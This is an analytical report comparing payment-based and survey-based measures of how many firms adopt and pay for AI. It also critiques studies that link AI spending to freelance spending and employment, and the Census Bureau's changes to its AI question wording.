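The median fell while AI use was expanding fastest, so a regulator who followed only the median would have concluded that use was shrinking. The number of paying firms, their total spending and the spending of a fixed group of firms together give a much better picture. However, Chase (2026) judged in an August bulletin, based partly on a survey of about 700 owners, that most small firms were still testing and integrating AI tools "without making large paid commitments".

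### Why Ramp's rate was so much higher

Ramp's estimate for December 2025, made before its June 2026 revision, was 46.6%, compared with 17.7% in the Chase data. Ramp's rate is monthly and the Chase rate is cumulative, which should make the Chase rate higher. If both used the same rule, the gap would be wider than 29 points.

The mix of firms accounts for much of the gap between Ramp and Chase. The rates for employers and non-employers imply that about 78% of the Chase firms have no employees, and such firms have little reason to buy corporate cards and expense software. Limiting the Chase sample to employers narrows the gap to about 20 points. Industry alone doesn't explain the rest, since even the information industry, which had the highest rate in the Chase sample at 39.3%, was below Ramp's average for all industries. Investor funding doesn't explain it either, since Ramp's rate in March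 2026 was 45% even among clients without venture capital or private equity owners.

Some of the remainder may arise because the companies see different payments. JPMorganChase describes its data as transactions from deposit accounts and does not say whether they include purchases on the firms' credit cards. A small firm could easily put a $20 subscription on a credit card, and the deposit account would then show only a payment to the card issuer. If half of all paying firms did this, the true rate would be about 35%, so the 29 points should not all be attributed to the choice of firms.

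The choice of firms also affects comparisons between industries. In the Chase data, information firms were more than four times as likely to have adopted AI as construction firms (39.3% against 8.9%). In Ramp's September 2026 data, they were less than twice as likely to pay for it. Information firms lead in both sources, but the share of construction firms paying for AI is very different.

### Card data from the UK and elsewhere

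British data help measure credit card spending because they come from a card issuer, Capital on Tap. It tracks the share of its cardholders, which are small and medium-sized firms, that buy from an identified AI provider each quarter. That share rose from 1.1% in early 2023 to 12.8% in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes reported in October that it had reached 14.5% in the third quarter, up from 8% a year earlier (*UK Small Firms' Software Spending Rose 19.4%, Capital on Tap Data Show*). The data cover hundreds of thousands of businesses, according to *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026).

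So the measured rate of paid adoption among small firms is low even when the data include credit card purchases. The comparison is loose because the British figures leave out app-store subscriptions and contracts billed by invoice, and a firm may hold other cards. Still, it makes it less likely that missing card payments explain most of the gap between Chase and Ramp.

Another British source shows the same contrast as the American data, within a single country. Spendesk's *State of AI Spend in the UK* reports that 72% of UK organisations on its spending platform paid for AI in 2025. This cannot be typical of British business, because the ONS, the UK's official statistics office, found that only 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees, and 28% of those with fewer than ten, reported using AI in June 2026. Across Europe, Spendesk (2026) counted €33.8 million of AI purchases in 2025 by its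 more than 2,500 client companies, 73% of which used AI. That is roughly €1,500 a month for each company using AI, while the typical AI buyer at Capital on Tap spent about £25 a month in mid-2026. A few heavy spenders can raise the Spendesk average, but the two companies clearly serve different kinds of firm.

The typical British bill stayed at around £48 a quarter from spring 2023 to early 2025 while adoption spread, and then climbed to £75.60 by the second quarter of 2026. It did not fall as the American bill did, probably because Capital on Tap's series starts after cheap chatbots arrived and covers only specialised AI providers. The series therefore included few expensive older tools, so new subscribers with small bills did not pull the typical bill down. Most of the later rise came in 2026, after the Chase data end. The typical purchase grew only from £16.65 to £18.10 over the whole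 period, so the bill rose mainly because firms bought more often. The share of buyers with two or more providers also rose, from 11.6% to 28.2%.

Capital on Tap's figures also show why it matters whether an overseer counts customers or money. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic received 54.1% of AI spending and OpenAI 27.3%, but 65.2% of buyers paid OpenAI and 48.9% paid Anthropic. The average Anthropic customer therefore spent about 2.6 times as much with Anthropic as the average OpenAI customer spent with OpenAI. Anthropic's lead was in spending, although the headline of Hunt's article describes it as a lead in "subscriptions". One quarter earlier, OpenAI had led in spending by 41.8% to 34%.

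Building and transport are at the low end of the industry ranking in both countries. Capital on Tap found adoption of 8% in building and 4.9% in transport, close to the 8.9% and 5.4% in the Chase data, although the two sources cover different dates and count adoption differently.

Evidence from other card companies is thinner. Pleo's *26Q1 European Finance Index* ranked OpenAI 18th among UK merchants by number of paying customers in early 2026, but didn't give the share of customers who paid it. In Australia, Weel publishes an index based on its business cards and argues that small firms are the most likely to use AI tools as soon as they pay for them. If so, payments would be a better guide to use among small firms than large ones. This is plausible, but testing it requires usage data. The Australian bank Westpac counted 150,000 retail customers paying for AI each month, according to Cyber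 Daily's *Westpac finds AI subscriptions have skyrocketed* (2026), but that figure is weak evidence about firms.

### National invoice systems

Every source so far covers one company's customers. Tax authorities could avoid that problem where the law requires firms to report their invoices. Chile launched electronic invoicing in 2003 and made it compulsory for all firms by January 2018. Its central bank has since worked on a data platform for these tax documents, which *Adopción de plataforma de Big Data en el Banco Central de Chile* (Rosales Salinas, 2021) describes. CIAT's *Electronic invoicing* traces the spread of electronic invoicing to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Italy.

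No published study appears to have used such a system to measure payments for AI. The nearest precedent is BBVA Research's *Investment in intangible assets in Spain* (2025), which used more than 250,000 invoice payments by 37,000 of the bank's client firms to estimate investment in intangible assets, a category much broader than AI.

A national system could extend coverage to nearly all firms and, in some countries, add detail about the product purchased. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America, notes that Brazilian states already use prices from electronic invoices to set reference prices for public purchasing. The same invoice detail could in principle distinguish an AI subscription from other software.

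Foreign sellers are the main obstacle to measuring these payments. Duprez, Dhyne and Komatsu (2023) built a database of transactions between companies in Belgium from the client lists that firms file for value added tax. The database would apparently omit a Belgian firm's direct payment to a model provider in California. It would include a purchase through a Belgian reseller, but that might look like any other software purchase. Only staff of the National Bank of Belgium may use the data.

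## Studies linking AI payments to freelance spending and employment

A count of the firms that pay for AI cannot be used to tell whether anyone has lost work as a result. To try to find out, economists at Ramp have combined AI payments with other records of the same firms in two papers. In one, firms spent less on freelancers as they bought AI. In the other, the firms that spent the most on AI per employee later hired more staff than similar firms did.

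### Freelance platforms and AI providers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares Ramp clients' quarterly spending on online labour marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where firms hire freelancers by the task, with their spending on leading AI model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The data run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover firms that bought freelance work before ChatGPT came out. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. Ramp's summary of the paper, *AI's first substitution*, reports that more than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 have stopped entirely.

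Those trends alone are weak evidence of substitution, because firms of every kind bought more AI in those years. Stevens therefore sorted firms by exposure, meaning the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. If AI replaces freelancers, the most exposed firms should cut their freelance spending most and take up AI fastest. The regression has the usual form for this kind of comparison:

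```
share(i,t) = firm(i) + quarter(t)
             + Σ β(g,k) × [firm i is in group g] × [t = k] + error(i,t)
```

Here share(i,t) is the percentage of firm i's spending in quarter t that goes to freelance marketplaces or, in a second run, to AI providers. The firm term removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter term removes changes that all firms share. What remains is β(g,k), which measures how much further exposure group g had moved by quarter k than the least exposed group. (The printed equation has k where the last condition needs t, presumably a slip.)

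By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group had raised its AI share by 0.8 percentage points more than the least exposed group and had cut its freelance share by 15 percentage points more. The rate of substitution is the rise in AI spending divided by the matching fall in freelance spending. Stevens reports $0.03 of extra AI spending per dollar of lost freelance spending for the most exposed firms and $0.30 for the middle group.

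### How large is the saving?

The paper's numbers for the most exposed firms are inconsistent. A rate of $0.03 per dollar implies that AI is 33 times cheaper, but the text gives 20 to 25 times. The two coefficients, 15 points and 0.8 points, imply about 19 times, or $0.05 per dollar. Rounding could raise the last ratio to nearly 21, but not to 25 or 33. Ramp puts "$0.03" and "roughly 25x" in consecutive sentences. The paper's public listing shows only the original version of 28 January 2026, and Ramp's later paper on employment repeats the three-cent figure, so the discrepancy appears not to have been corrected.

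More importantly, none of these figures measures the price of doing a freelancer's job with AI. Across the whole sample, the AI share rose by 2.85 points and the freelance share fell by 0.52 points, which is about $5.50 of new AI spending for each dollar of lost freelance spending. Most of the AI spending must have served other purposes. The regression isolates the small part that varies with a firm's earlier use of freelancers, but the tenfold difference between the middle and top groups suggests that the ratio is not stable even for this part.

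The ratio also leaves out the time of the employee who now does the work. Suppose a firm used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for marketing copy and now spends $30 on AI and $200 on four hours of an employee's time. The old cost is then about four times the new one, instead of 33 times. The ratio may also miss some AI costs, because spending on Google and Microsoft models is hard to separate from what firms pay those companies for other products.

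### Other reasons for freelance spending to fall

It is unclear which firms make up the most exposed group. Stevens calls the groups quartiles, which suggests that each has the same number of firms, but labels them with spending shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, which suggests cut-offs in how much a firm spent on freelancers. If a quarter of the firms had cut their freelance share by 15 points and every firm counted equally, the average share would have fallen by nearly four points, but it was only 0.66% to begin with. The most exposed firms must therefore be either far fewer than a quarter of the sample or much smaller spenders than the rest.

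The way the sample was chosen would also produce a decline without AI. A company that redesigned its website in early 2022 would count as highly exposed, and it would have little reason to hire another web designer in 2025. Firms picked for unusually high spending on something tend to spend less on it later, and those that spent the most initially tend to cut back the most, which is the same pattern the paper attributes to AI.

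A third possibility is that firms' other spending grew. If a firm keeps paying freelancers the same amount while its total spending on Ramp rises 4.7-fold, the freelance share drops from 0.66% to 0.14%. Growth of that size across the whole sample seems unlikely, but smaller growth could explain part of the fall. Growth in other spending cannot explain why more than half of the firms stopped buying freelance work.

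The dates raise further doubts. Stevens places ChatGPT's release in October 2022, but OpenAI released it on 30 November. His treatment period starts in the third quarter of 2022, so it includes five months before the release. The estimates also have a pre-trend in the last quarter of 2021, a sign that exposed firms were already diverging from the others. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from a Stanford research institute, notes that the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply in March 2022. Start-ups that relied on investors' money had good reason to cut freelancers first, since they owed them no redundancy pay. The wrong date probably changes the estimates for late 2025 only a little, but it weakens the claim that ChatGPT was the cause.

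The direction of the result is still plausible. Freelancers often sell short, well-defined pieces of writing, design and code, which language models do well, and mean reversion would not by itself lead former freelance buyers to adopt AI faster. But firms that hire online freelancers may be more digital than others, and so quicker to try any new software. The paper is reasonable evidence that firms replaced some freelance work with AI, but poor evidence of how much money they saved.

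### Linking payments to headcount

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used web domains to match Ramp's payment records to workforce data from Revelio Labs, which reconstructs firms' headcounts from public online professional profiles. The matched sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. To be included, a firm needed six consecutive months of at least $5,000 in total spending on Ramp.

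The paper uses a stricter definition of adoption than the Ramp AI Index, which counts any payment in a month. A firm adopts AI in the first month of its earliest run of three consecutive months with at least $100 of AI spending in each:

```
G(i) = first month t in which AI(i,t), AI(i,t+1) and AI(i,t+2) are all ≥ $100
```

After that month, the firm is permanently counted as an adopter. The rule excludes an employee's brief experiment, but it also counts a five-person firm with three $20 subscriptions among the "never adopters", although the firm spends $12 per employee.

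The paper measures spending intensity over the first three months, using the headcount from the month before adoption:

```
intensity(i) = [AI(i,G) + AI(i,G+1) + AI(i,G+2)] / [3 × headcount(i,G−1)]
```

A firm with 25 employees and AI bills of $600, $900 and $1,050 has an intensity of $34. The top third of adopters by intensity form the high-intensity group, and the rest form the low-intensity group.

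| | Never adopted | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Average AI spending per employee per month | none by this rule | $2.78 | $33.67 |

"High-intensity" spending in this study is modest by current standards. Ramp put median AI spending among all paying firms at $15.70 in September 2026, about half what the average high-intensity adopter in the study spent.

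Kharazian and colleagues compare each month's adopters with firms in the same intensity group that adopted later, using only the months before those firms adopted, and adjust for sector. They don't compare adopters directly with never-adopters because adopters were already growing faster than other firms, so that comparison would attribute to AI growth that began before adoption. For example, if a firm adopts in January 2024 and grows from 25 to 30 people in a year (20%), while comparable firms that will adopt in 2025 grow by 9% over the same months, the estimated effect is about 10%. They make this comparison for every group of adopters and every later month, then average the results.

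High-intensity adopters had 10.2% more staff than expected from the comparison, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 15%. Their entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Low-intensity adopters showed no detectable change in either measure; their total headcount was 0.6% lower, well within the margin of error.

The 10.2% is an average over the two years after adoption, and the estimated effect grows from about 7% after six months to 21% after a year, 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years. The two-year figure comes from very few firms. The authors can assign a firm to an intensity group only if they see its first three months of AI spending, so the latest adopters they can use for comparison started in December 2025. The two-year estimate can therefore use only firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and those firms were unusual.

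Reports of the study often leave out its qualifications. Kharazian (2026) writes in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs* that firms that adopt AI grow headcount by 10.2%, before explaining that high-intensity adopters account for all of the growth. SIEPR mentions the result twice, and the second time describes it as employment growth of 10% "among firms adopting AI". But the 10% is a difference from a comparison group, and it applies to fewer than a third of the adopters. Averaged over all 5,633 adopters, the two estimates come to about 2.6%.

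### How freelancers can lose work while staff numbers grow

Ramp's two papers cover different groups of workers. Freelancers hired through Upwork are not employees, so a firm can end its freelance contracts, give the tasks to an employee with a chatbot and still expand its sales team. AI could even help cause the hiring if it makes new products cheap enough to launch. Kharazian favours a similar explanation, in which small firms use AI to take on work they previously could not afford.

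Growth alone could also produce both findings. For example, a start-up that raises $10 million might hire permanent staff, buy AI tools for them and need freelancers less. Its headcount and AI spending would rise and its freelance share would fall because of the investment. A third of the adopters in the headcount study had venture capital backing, compared with under a tenth of never-adopters.

### What the selection of growing firms does to the causal claim

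The choice of comparison group makes a large difference to the results:

| Change in total headcount | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with later adopters | -0.6% | +10.2% |
| Early-warning flags before adoption | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Compared with never-adopters | +6.5% | +12.6% |
| Early-warning flags before adoption | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

A flag marks a month before adoption in which the two groups already showed a statistically significant difference. For low-intensity firms, an apparent gain of 6.5% disappears when they are compared with later adopters, so selection explains all of it. For high-intensity firms, most of the gain remains, which is the paper's best evidence that selection is not the only cause. However, three flags in 11 months is more than chance would normally produce, since a 5% test should flag about one month in 20.

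Comparing early adopters with later ones also doesn't solve the problem of timing. If firms tend to buy AI when they are about to expand, early adopters will expand around the time they adopt, while later adopters will not have expanded yet. The two groups could look identical beforehand and diverge afterwards even if AI had no effect. Kharazian and colleagues interpret the gradual rise over six to 12 months as a learning curve, but hiring after a funding round would produce the same pattern.

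The definition of intensity may make this worse. It divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption, so a firm that grows from 10 to 15 people in those three months and buys a subscription for each of them appears to spend more per person than it does. Some firms may enter the high-intensity group because they are growing fast. The $100 minimum to qualify as an adopter works out to $20 per employee at a firm of five and 50 cents at a firm of 200. The high-intensity group therefore consists partly of small firms, where three extra hires are enough to raise headcount by 10%. The minimum also partly explains Kharazian's observation that small firms use AI less often but more intensively.

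The study also uses a firm's records only in months when it has at least five employees and $5,000 of spending on Ramp, so small firms can drop out of the data when they do badly. For example, an adopter that shrinks from eight employees to four is no longer counted. The same rule applies to the comparison firms, so it is unclear which way this biases the results.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions whether such low spending could cause such large growth. The average firm in the high-intensity group spends about $900 a month on AI, or $10,800 a year. For that firm, a 10.2% gain in employment means 2.7 extra employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. A cheap tool can sometimes have a large effect, and spending rose after the first three months, but AI spending looks more like a marker of ambitious, well-funded firms than the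 cause of their growth.

Samples of AI adopters can also skew towards large firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies with more employees were more likely to become OpenAI enterprise customers. The hidden differences between adopters and non-adopters would not be the same in a study of those customers as in a study of Ramp's start-ups, so the two studies' results might differ.

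Some figures in the headcount paper also need checking. The text gives an adoption rate of 12% for firms with fewer than ten workers, but the chart shows 14.3%, and there are similar mismatches for firms without engineers. Ramp Economics Lab still listed the June version, with the same headline results, in early December 2026.

### Few jobs in the firms with the gains

The high-intensity adopters employed only about 44,000 people in total just before they adopted, so a 10.2% gain represents roughly 4,500 jobs. The low-intensity adopters employed about 770,000, and the confidence range for their result runs from a 3.7% fall to a 2.6% rise, or from about 28,000 jobs lost to 20,000 gained. These job counts are rough because the study weights firms equally regardless of size. Even so, the claim that AI "isn't killing jobs" goes well beyond the data, because the low-intensity adopters could have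 lost several times as many jobs as the high-intensity adopters gained without the study detecting it.

There is also a small sign of a shift toward senior staff at those larger firms. The entry-level share of their workers fell by about half a percentage point relative to later adopters, while the share of managers and more senior staff rose by about 0.7 points. Half a point is about one job at a firm of 193 people, but these firms employ most of the adopters' workers.

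High-intensity adopters in the information sector gained 13.4%, but no other sector had a statistically significant gain, which further limits the claim. The estimates for heavy spenders in finance and manufacturing are slightly negative. Those firms should already show some gain if the study previews the wider economy, as Ramp implies when it describes its clients as the businesses that others "should and will end up learning from".

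A difference in scale mostly explains why the entry-level gain seems to contradict *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and young workers. That study used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The high-intensity firms had about 16,500 entry-level workers, so a 12% gain is about 2,000 jobs, far too few to affect a national trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own results descriptive. They consider comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms promising, but warn that such comparisons are complicated by firms' reasons for adopting, poor measurement, changes made in anticipation of AI and effects on other firms.

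Any study of this design can easily miss effects on other firms. If an adopter wins customers from a rival that has not yet adopted, the adopter hires and the rival shrinks. The estimated effect of AI then includes both the adopter's gain and the rival's loss, although total employment has not changed. A study can also miss new jobs that offset cuts elsewhere. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that start-ups with more exposure to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles, while the creation of new firms offset the losses. A panel of established Ramp clients would miss many of those new firms.

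### The opposite result in Denmark

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), researchers at Denmark's central bank, studied the same question with official data in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They linked a government survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was about 6% below trend after two years, relative to non-adopters, and about 11% below by late 2025. The whole decline came from reduced hiring at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff.

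The high-intensity firms in the American study average 27 employees, which puts them in the same size range. Differences between the two countries' firms may explain some of the contrast, since many of Ramp's adopters are venture-backed software companies. The studies also use different benchmarks. A trend drawn through the post-pandemic rebound may have been too steep for any firm to sustain, which would make adopters look worse if their trend was steeper than other firms'. A benchmark of later adopters may have been too flat, for the timing reasons above. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim and note that a firm's AI use and hiring plans probably come from the same strategy.

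The Danish headcounts are more reliable than the American ones because they come from wage payments rather than online profiles, which may appear months after someone starts a job or not at all. The American study dates adoption to the month and includes the amount spent. The Danish survey dates adoption only to the year, but it also covers what kinds of AI firms used and whether they had found it profitable. In a third study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated that adoption raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% and found neither a gain nor a loss in employment.

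### Uses for an overseer of labour effects

Three studies of firms that adopted AI reached three different conclusions, so a labour ministry could not use linked payment data to say how many jobs AI had created or destroyed. It could, however, use the data to describe which firms adopt AI. EIG, an American research group, lists how AI-using firms differ from others among the questions policymakers need to answer, and the Ramp–Revelio comparison of headcount, growth, pay and funding shows these differences in useful detail.

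Payment data are also well suited to tracking freelance work. Ramp points out that freelancers lack unemployment insurance and fall outside the usual policy tools for job losses. They do not appear in their clients' payroll records either, but a cut in spending on them appears in payment data within weeks. The payment data show which firm stopped paying but not what happened to the freelancer, who may have found other clients. A tax authority could find out if it were able to match the payments to freelancers' declared incomes.

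Stronger causal evidence would require an event that changed firms' access to AI for reasons unrelated to their growth. A sudden price rise by one provider might work, if an analyst compared that provider's customers with a competitor's. Payment records would identify both groups before the price rose. The analyst should also choose a definition of intensity beforehand, because Kharazian and colleagues tried several, including total spending and the number of vendors, before choosing spending per employee.

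Governments could do much of this without a private company's workforce data. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, links American firms' responses to official surveys about AI with W-2 forms, the tax records of what each employee earned. Adding payment records would show the month each firm started paying for AI and how much it spent, which the surveys do not. The W-2s would provide headcounts that do not depend on who keeps an online profile.

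## How payment-based adoption rates compare with surveys

Ramp first estimated that 46.6% of its clients paid for AI in December 2025. That month, a US Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American firms used it. Surveys of executives and workers a few weeks earlier gave 78% and 41%, respectively. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the difference arises because the sources count different things.

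### Firms, workers and executives

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is a Census Bureau survey of firms, run every two weeks. Its sample of 1.2 million covers non-farm businesses with employees, and each firm gets the questions once every 12 weeks. The main BTOS adoption rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size.

The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gets about 1,000 responses a month from senior executives. In November 2025 it asked them which technologies their firm was using, from a list that included text generation with language models, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The executives are not paid to respond, and Atlanta Fed staff check their identities. Yotzov and colleagues consider this an advantage, because impostors can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such groups.

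The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) asks individuals whether they use generative AI for their job. Each wave collects about 5,000 responses from Americans aged 18 to 64 through a paid online panel (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The panel is not a random sample, but the researchers weight the answers to match official data, and the results agree closely with government surveys on hours, earnings and working from home.

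*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the three surveys at the end of 2025. Two have newer results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of Census data (Kent Applied, 2026), gives a BTOS rate of 24.6% for early autumn 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the RPS rate at 45.2% in the second quarter. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the questions for executives twice a year from 2026.

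| Source | Unit and weighting | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms, counted equally | AI use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% (December 2025); 24.6% (21 September to 4 October 2026) |
| SBU | Firms, weighted by employment | Current use of any listed technology | 78% (November 2025) |
| RPS | Employed adults | Use of generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025); 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
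| Ramp AI Index | Ramp's clients, counted equally | Any payment for AI in the month | 46.6% (December 2025, as first published); 55.9% (September 2026) |

These measures can give very different figures for the same economy. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 30% of workers use it themselves.

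Allen thinks differences of this kind explain a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the SBU. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures from extra AI questions that the BTOS carried that winter. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting seems to explain 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, or less than a quarter of the gap.

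The SBU's list of technologies probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. An executive may not consider a warehouse robot AI until it appears on a list, and the SBU rate for text generation alone was 54%. Executives may also know more about their firms than the people who answer the BTOS, or feel pressure to report progress with AI, as Allen notes. Another survey of executives also found widespread adoption, with a majority of more than 700 companies investing in AI in 2025 (Richmond Fed, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, 2026).

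The workers' answers suggest that the BTOS rate is too low. Anyone who uses AI at work is in an organisation where AI is used, so the share of workers at AI-using firms cannot be smaller than the share who use AI themselves. Yet such firms employed 32% of workers in the BTOS, while 35% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI for work in the previous week. The extra BTOS questions also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and firms that said yes employed 41% of workers. Even then, about 86% of the staff at those firms would have to use AI every week to match the RPS figure, whereas Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers used it.

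The two surveys cover somewhat different people, since the RPS includes government staff and the BTOS does not. An online panel may also attract people who are comfortable with new software. A Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026 reduces the conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), half of employees used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. That is below the BTOS's 32%, but for both figures to be right, seven in eight workers at AI-using firms would have to be regular users. Many firms where employees use AI therefore probably tell the Census Bureau that they don't use it.

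### The Census Bureau's change of question

Until autumn 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The wording was deliberately narrow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts such use with simple tasks like drafting emails. In the survey that began on 17 November 2025, the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) puts the adoption rate at 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of the increase came from the change in wording.

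In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp objected that a software company answering the old question would not know whether it produced "goods and services", and that the question ignored finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The Bureau's interviews with respondents supported both objections. Some said the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no at first, but further discussion showed that they used AI in hiring, accounting or project management, or through AI tools built into their software.

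The jumps in different industries suggest that the second problem mattered more. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Manufacturers know that they produce goods, so confusion over the phrase can hardly explain why their rate more than doubled. They must have been using AI mainly in office work that the old question excluded.

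European data suggest that the new question still misses many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the BTOS with the European Union's survey, which lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. Given the American production rate of about 7% in early 2025, this pattern predicts that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, twice the share the new question found. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that fewer firms say yes to one general question than to a list. The prediction is rough. The same method gives 45% for October 2025, when the production rate was 10%, and the relationship may not hold outside Europe.

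Ramp's article reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because the Bureau would lose the ability to track adoption from 2023 to 2025 and would essentially have to start again. Multiplying the old figures by a single factor would not make them comparable with the new ones, because the increase differed so much between industries. For example, multiplying manufacturing's old figure of 5% by the national factor of about 1.7 gives roughly 8%, not the 12% measured with the new question.

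The Bureau could have kept the series connected by asking half the sample the old question for a few months. The BTOS gets about 20,000 responses per survey, so 10,000 answers to each wording would have given fairly precise national rates, although estimates for small industries would have been rough. A consistent series would have preserved growth rates, which overseers often need, even if its level was too low. But the old question became less useful as firms started to use AI for office work, because it would have missed much of that growth.

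Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the BTOS wording changed again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also gives longer examples, such as generative tools for marketing and virtual agents for customer service. The examples may well raise the measured rate by reminding respondents of uses they had overlooked, while the unfamiliar name could lower it. Any jump or fall between the October and November results may therefore reflect the new wording rather than a change in adoption.

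Payment data avoid confusion over the wording of survey questions, but they can still have breaks in the series. Ramp's June 2026 revision raised OpenAI's implied adoption rate for April by about as much as the new Census question raised the national rate.

### Reweighting Ramp's rates to match American firms

Large firms are overrepresented among Ramp's clients, which explains some of the gap between its adoption rates and those in the BTOS. The table below weights Ramp's September 2026 rate for each size class by that class's share of American firms, using Allen's figures. The BTOS column shows Willison's averages of six surveys ending in early October.

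| Employees | Share of US firms | Ramp's rate | Contribution to the total, in points | BTOS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 47.5 | 21–24% |
| 50 to 249 | 4.1% | 62.5% | 2.6 | 28–34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 40.7% |
| All firms | 100% | 55.9% before reweighting | 50.7 | 24.6% in the latest survey |

Reweighting Ramp's adoption rate by firm size lowers it to about 51%, which narrows its gap with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey from 31 points to 26. Firm size therefore explains only about a sixth of the gap. The two rates also differ by at least 25 points within each size class.

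The size classes match only roughly because Ramp does not publish its cutoffs, but the conclusion does not depend on them. If Ramp's "small" class stopped at four employees, it would cover 57% of American firms, and the reweighted rate would be about 55%. The reweighted rate could not be below 50% with any cutoffs, because 50% is the lowest rate among Ramp's size classes.

Weighting Ramp's adoption rates by employment gives about 61%, because firms with 250 or more employees account for 56% of American jobs. That is nearly twice the BTOS's employment-weighted rate of 32% from the previous winter, but well below the SBU's 78%.

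### Why similar-sized firms still differ

Ramp's clients are probably unusual even among firms of their own size. JPMorganChase's bank records support this explanation, since only 26.1% of the small employers in them had ever paid for AI by December 2025. That is much closer to the BTOS rate of 18% than to Ramp's 46.6%, so measuring adoption through payments does not by itself produce a high rate.

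The choice of firms and the definition of use can change how an industry compares with the average, as healthcare shows. In September 2026 Ramp put adoption in healthcare at 42.5%, more than 13 points below its average for all clients. In the BTOS, healthcare was slightly above the national average, at 27.6% against 24.6%. Goldschlag notes that industry rates have standard errors of one to three points, so the BTOS lead could be chance, but chance cannot easily explain Ramp's much larger gap. Clinics may use AI mainly inside medical software, which survey respondents can report but payments to AI sellers may not show. Ramp's healthcare clients may also be more typical of their industry than its other clients are of theirs. A health regulator that saw only Ramp's data might wrongly conclude that its sector lagged well behind the rest of the economy.

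Non-response adds uncertainty to the BTOS. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses responded while the survey included extra AI questions, a response rate of around 10%. Suppose the true rate of AI use was Ramp's reweighted 51%, and that a tenth of firms responded to the latest survey, with 24.6% of them using AI. Then about 54% of non-respondents would have to use AI, more than twice the rate among respondents. A difference that large seems unlikely, though a smaller one is possible in either direction. Owners who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, or fast-growing firms may be too busy to fill in government surveys.

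Respondents who do not know whether their firm uses AI cannot explain the gap either. They made up 10–11% of answers in late 2025. The adoption rate would rise from 18% to about 29% if all their firms used AI, but only to about 20% if their firms used it at the same rate as the others. Respondents who wrongly think they know are harder to count. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) warns that people may use AI inside specialised software without realising it.

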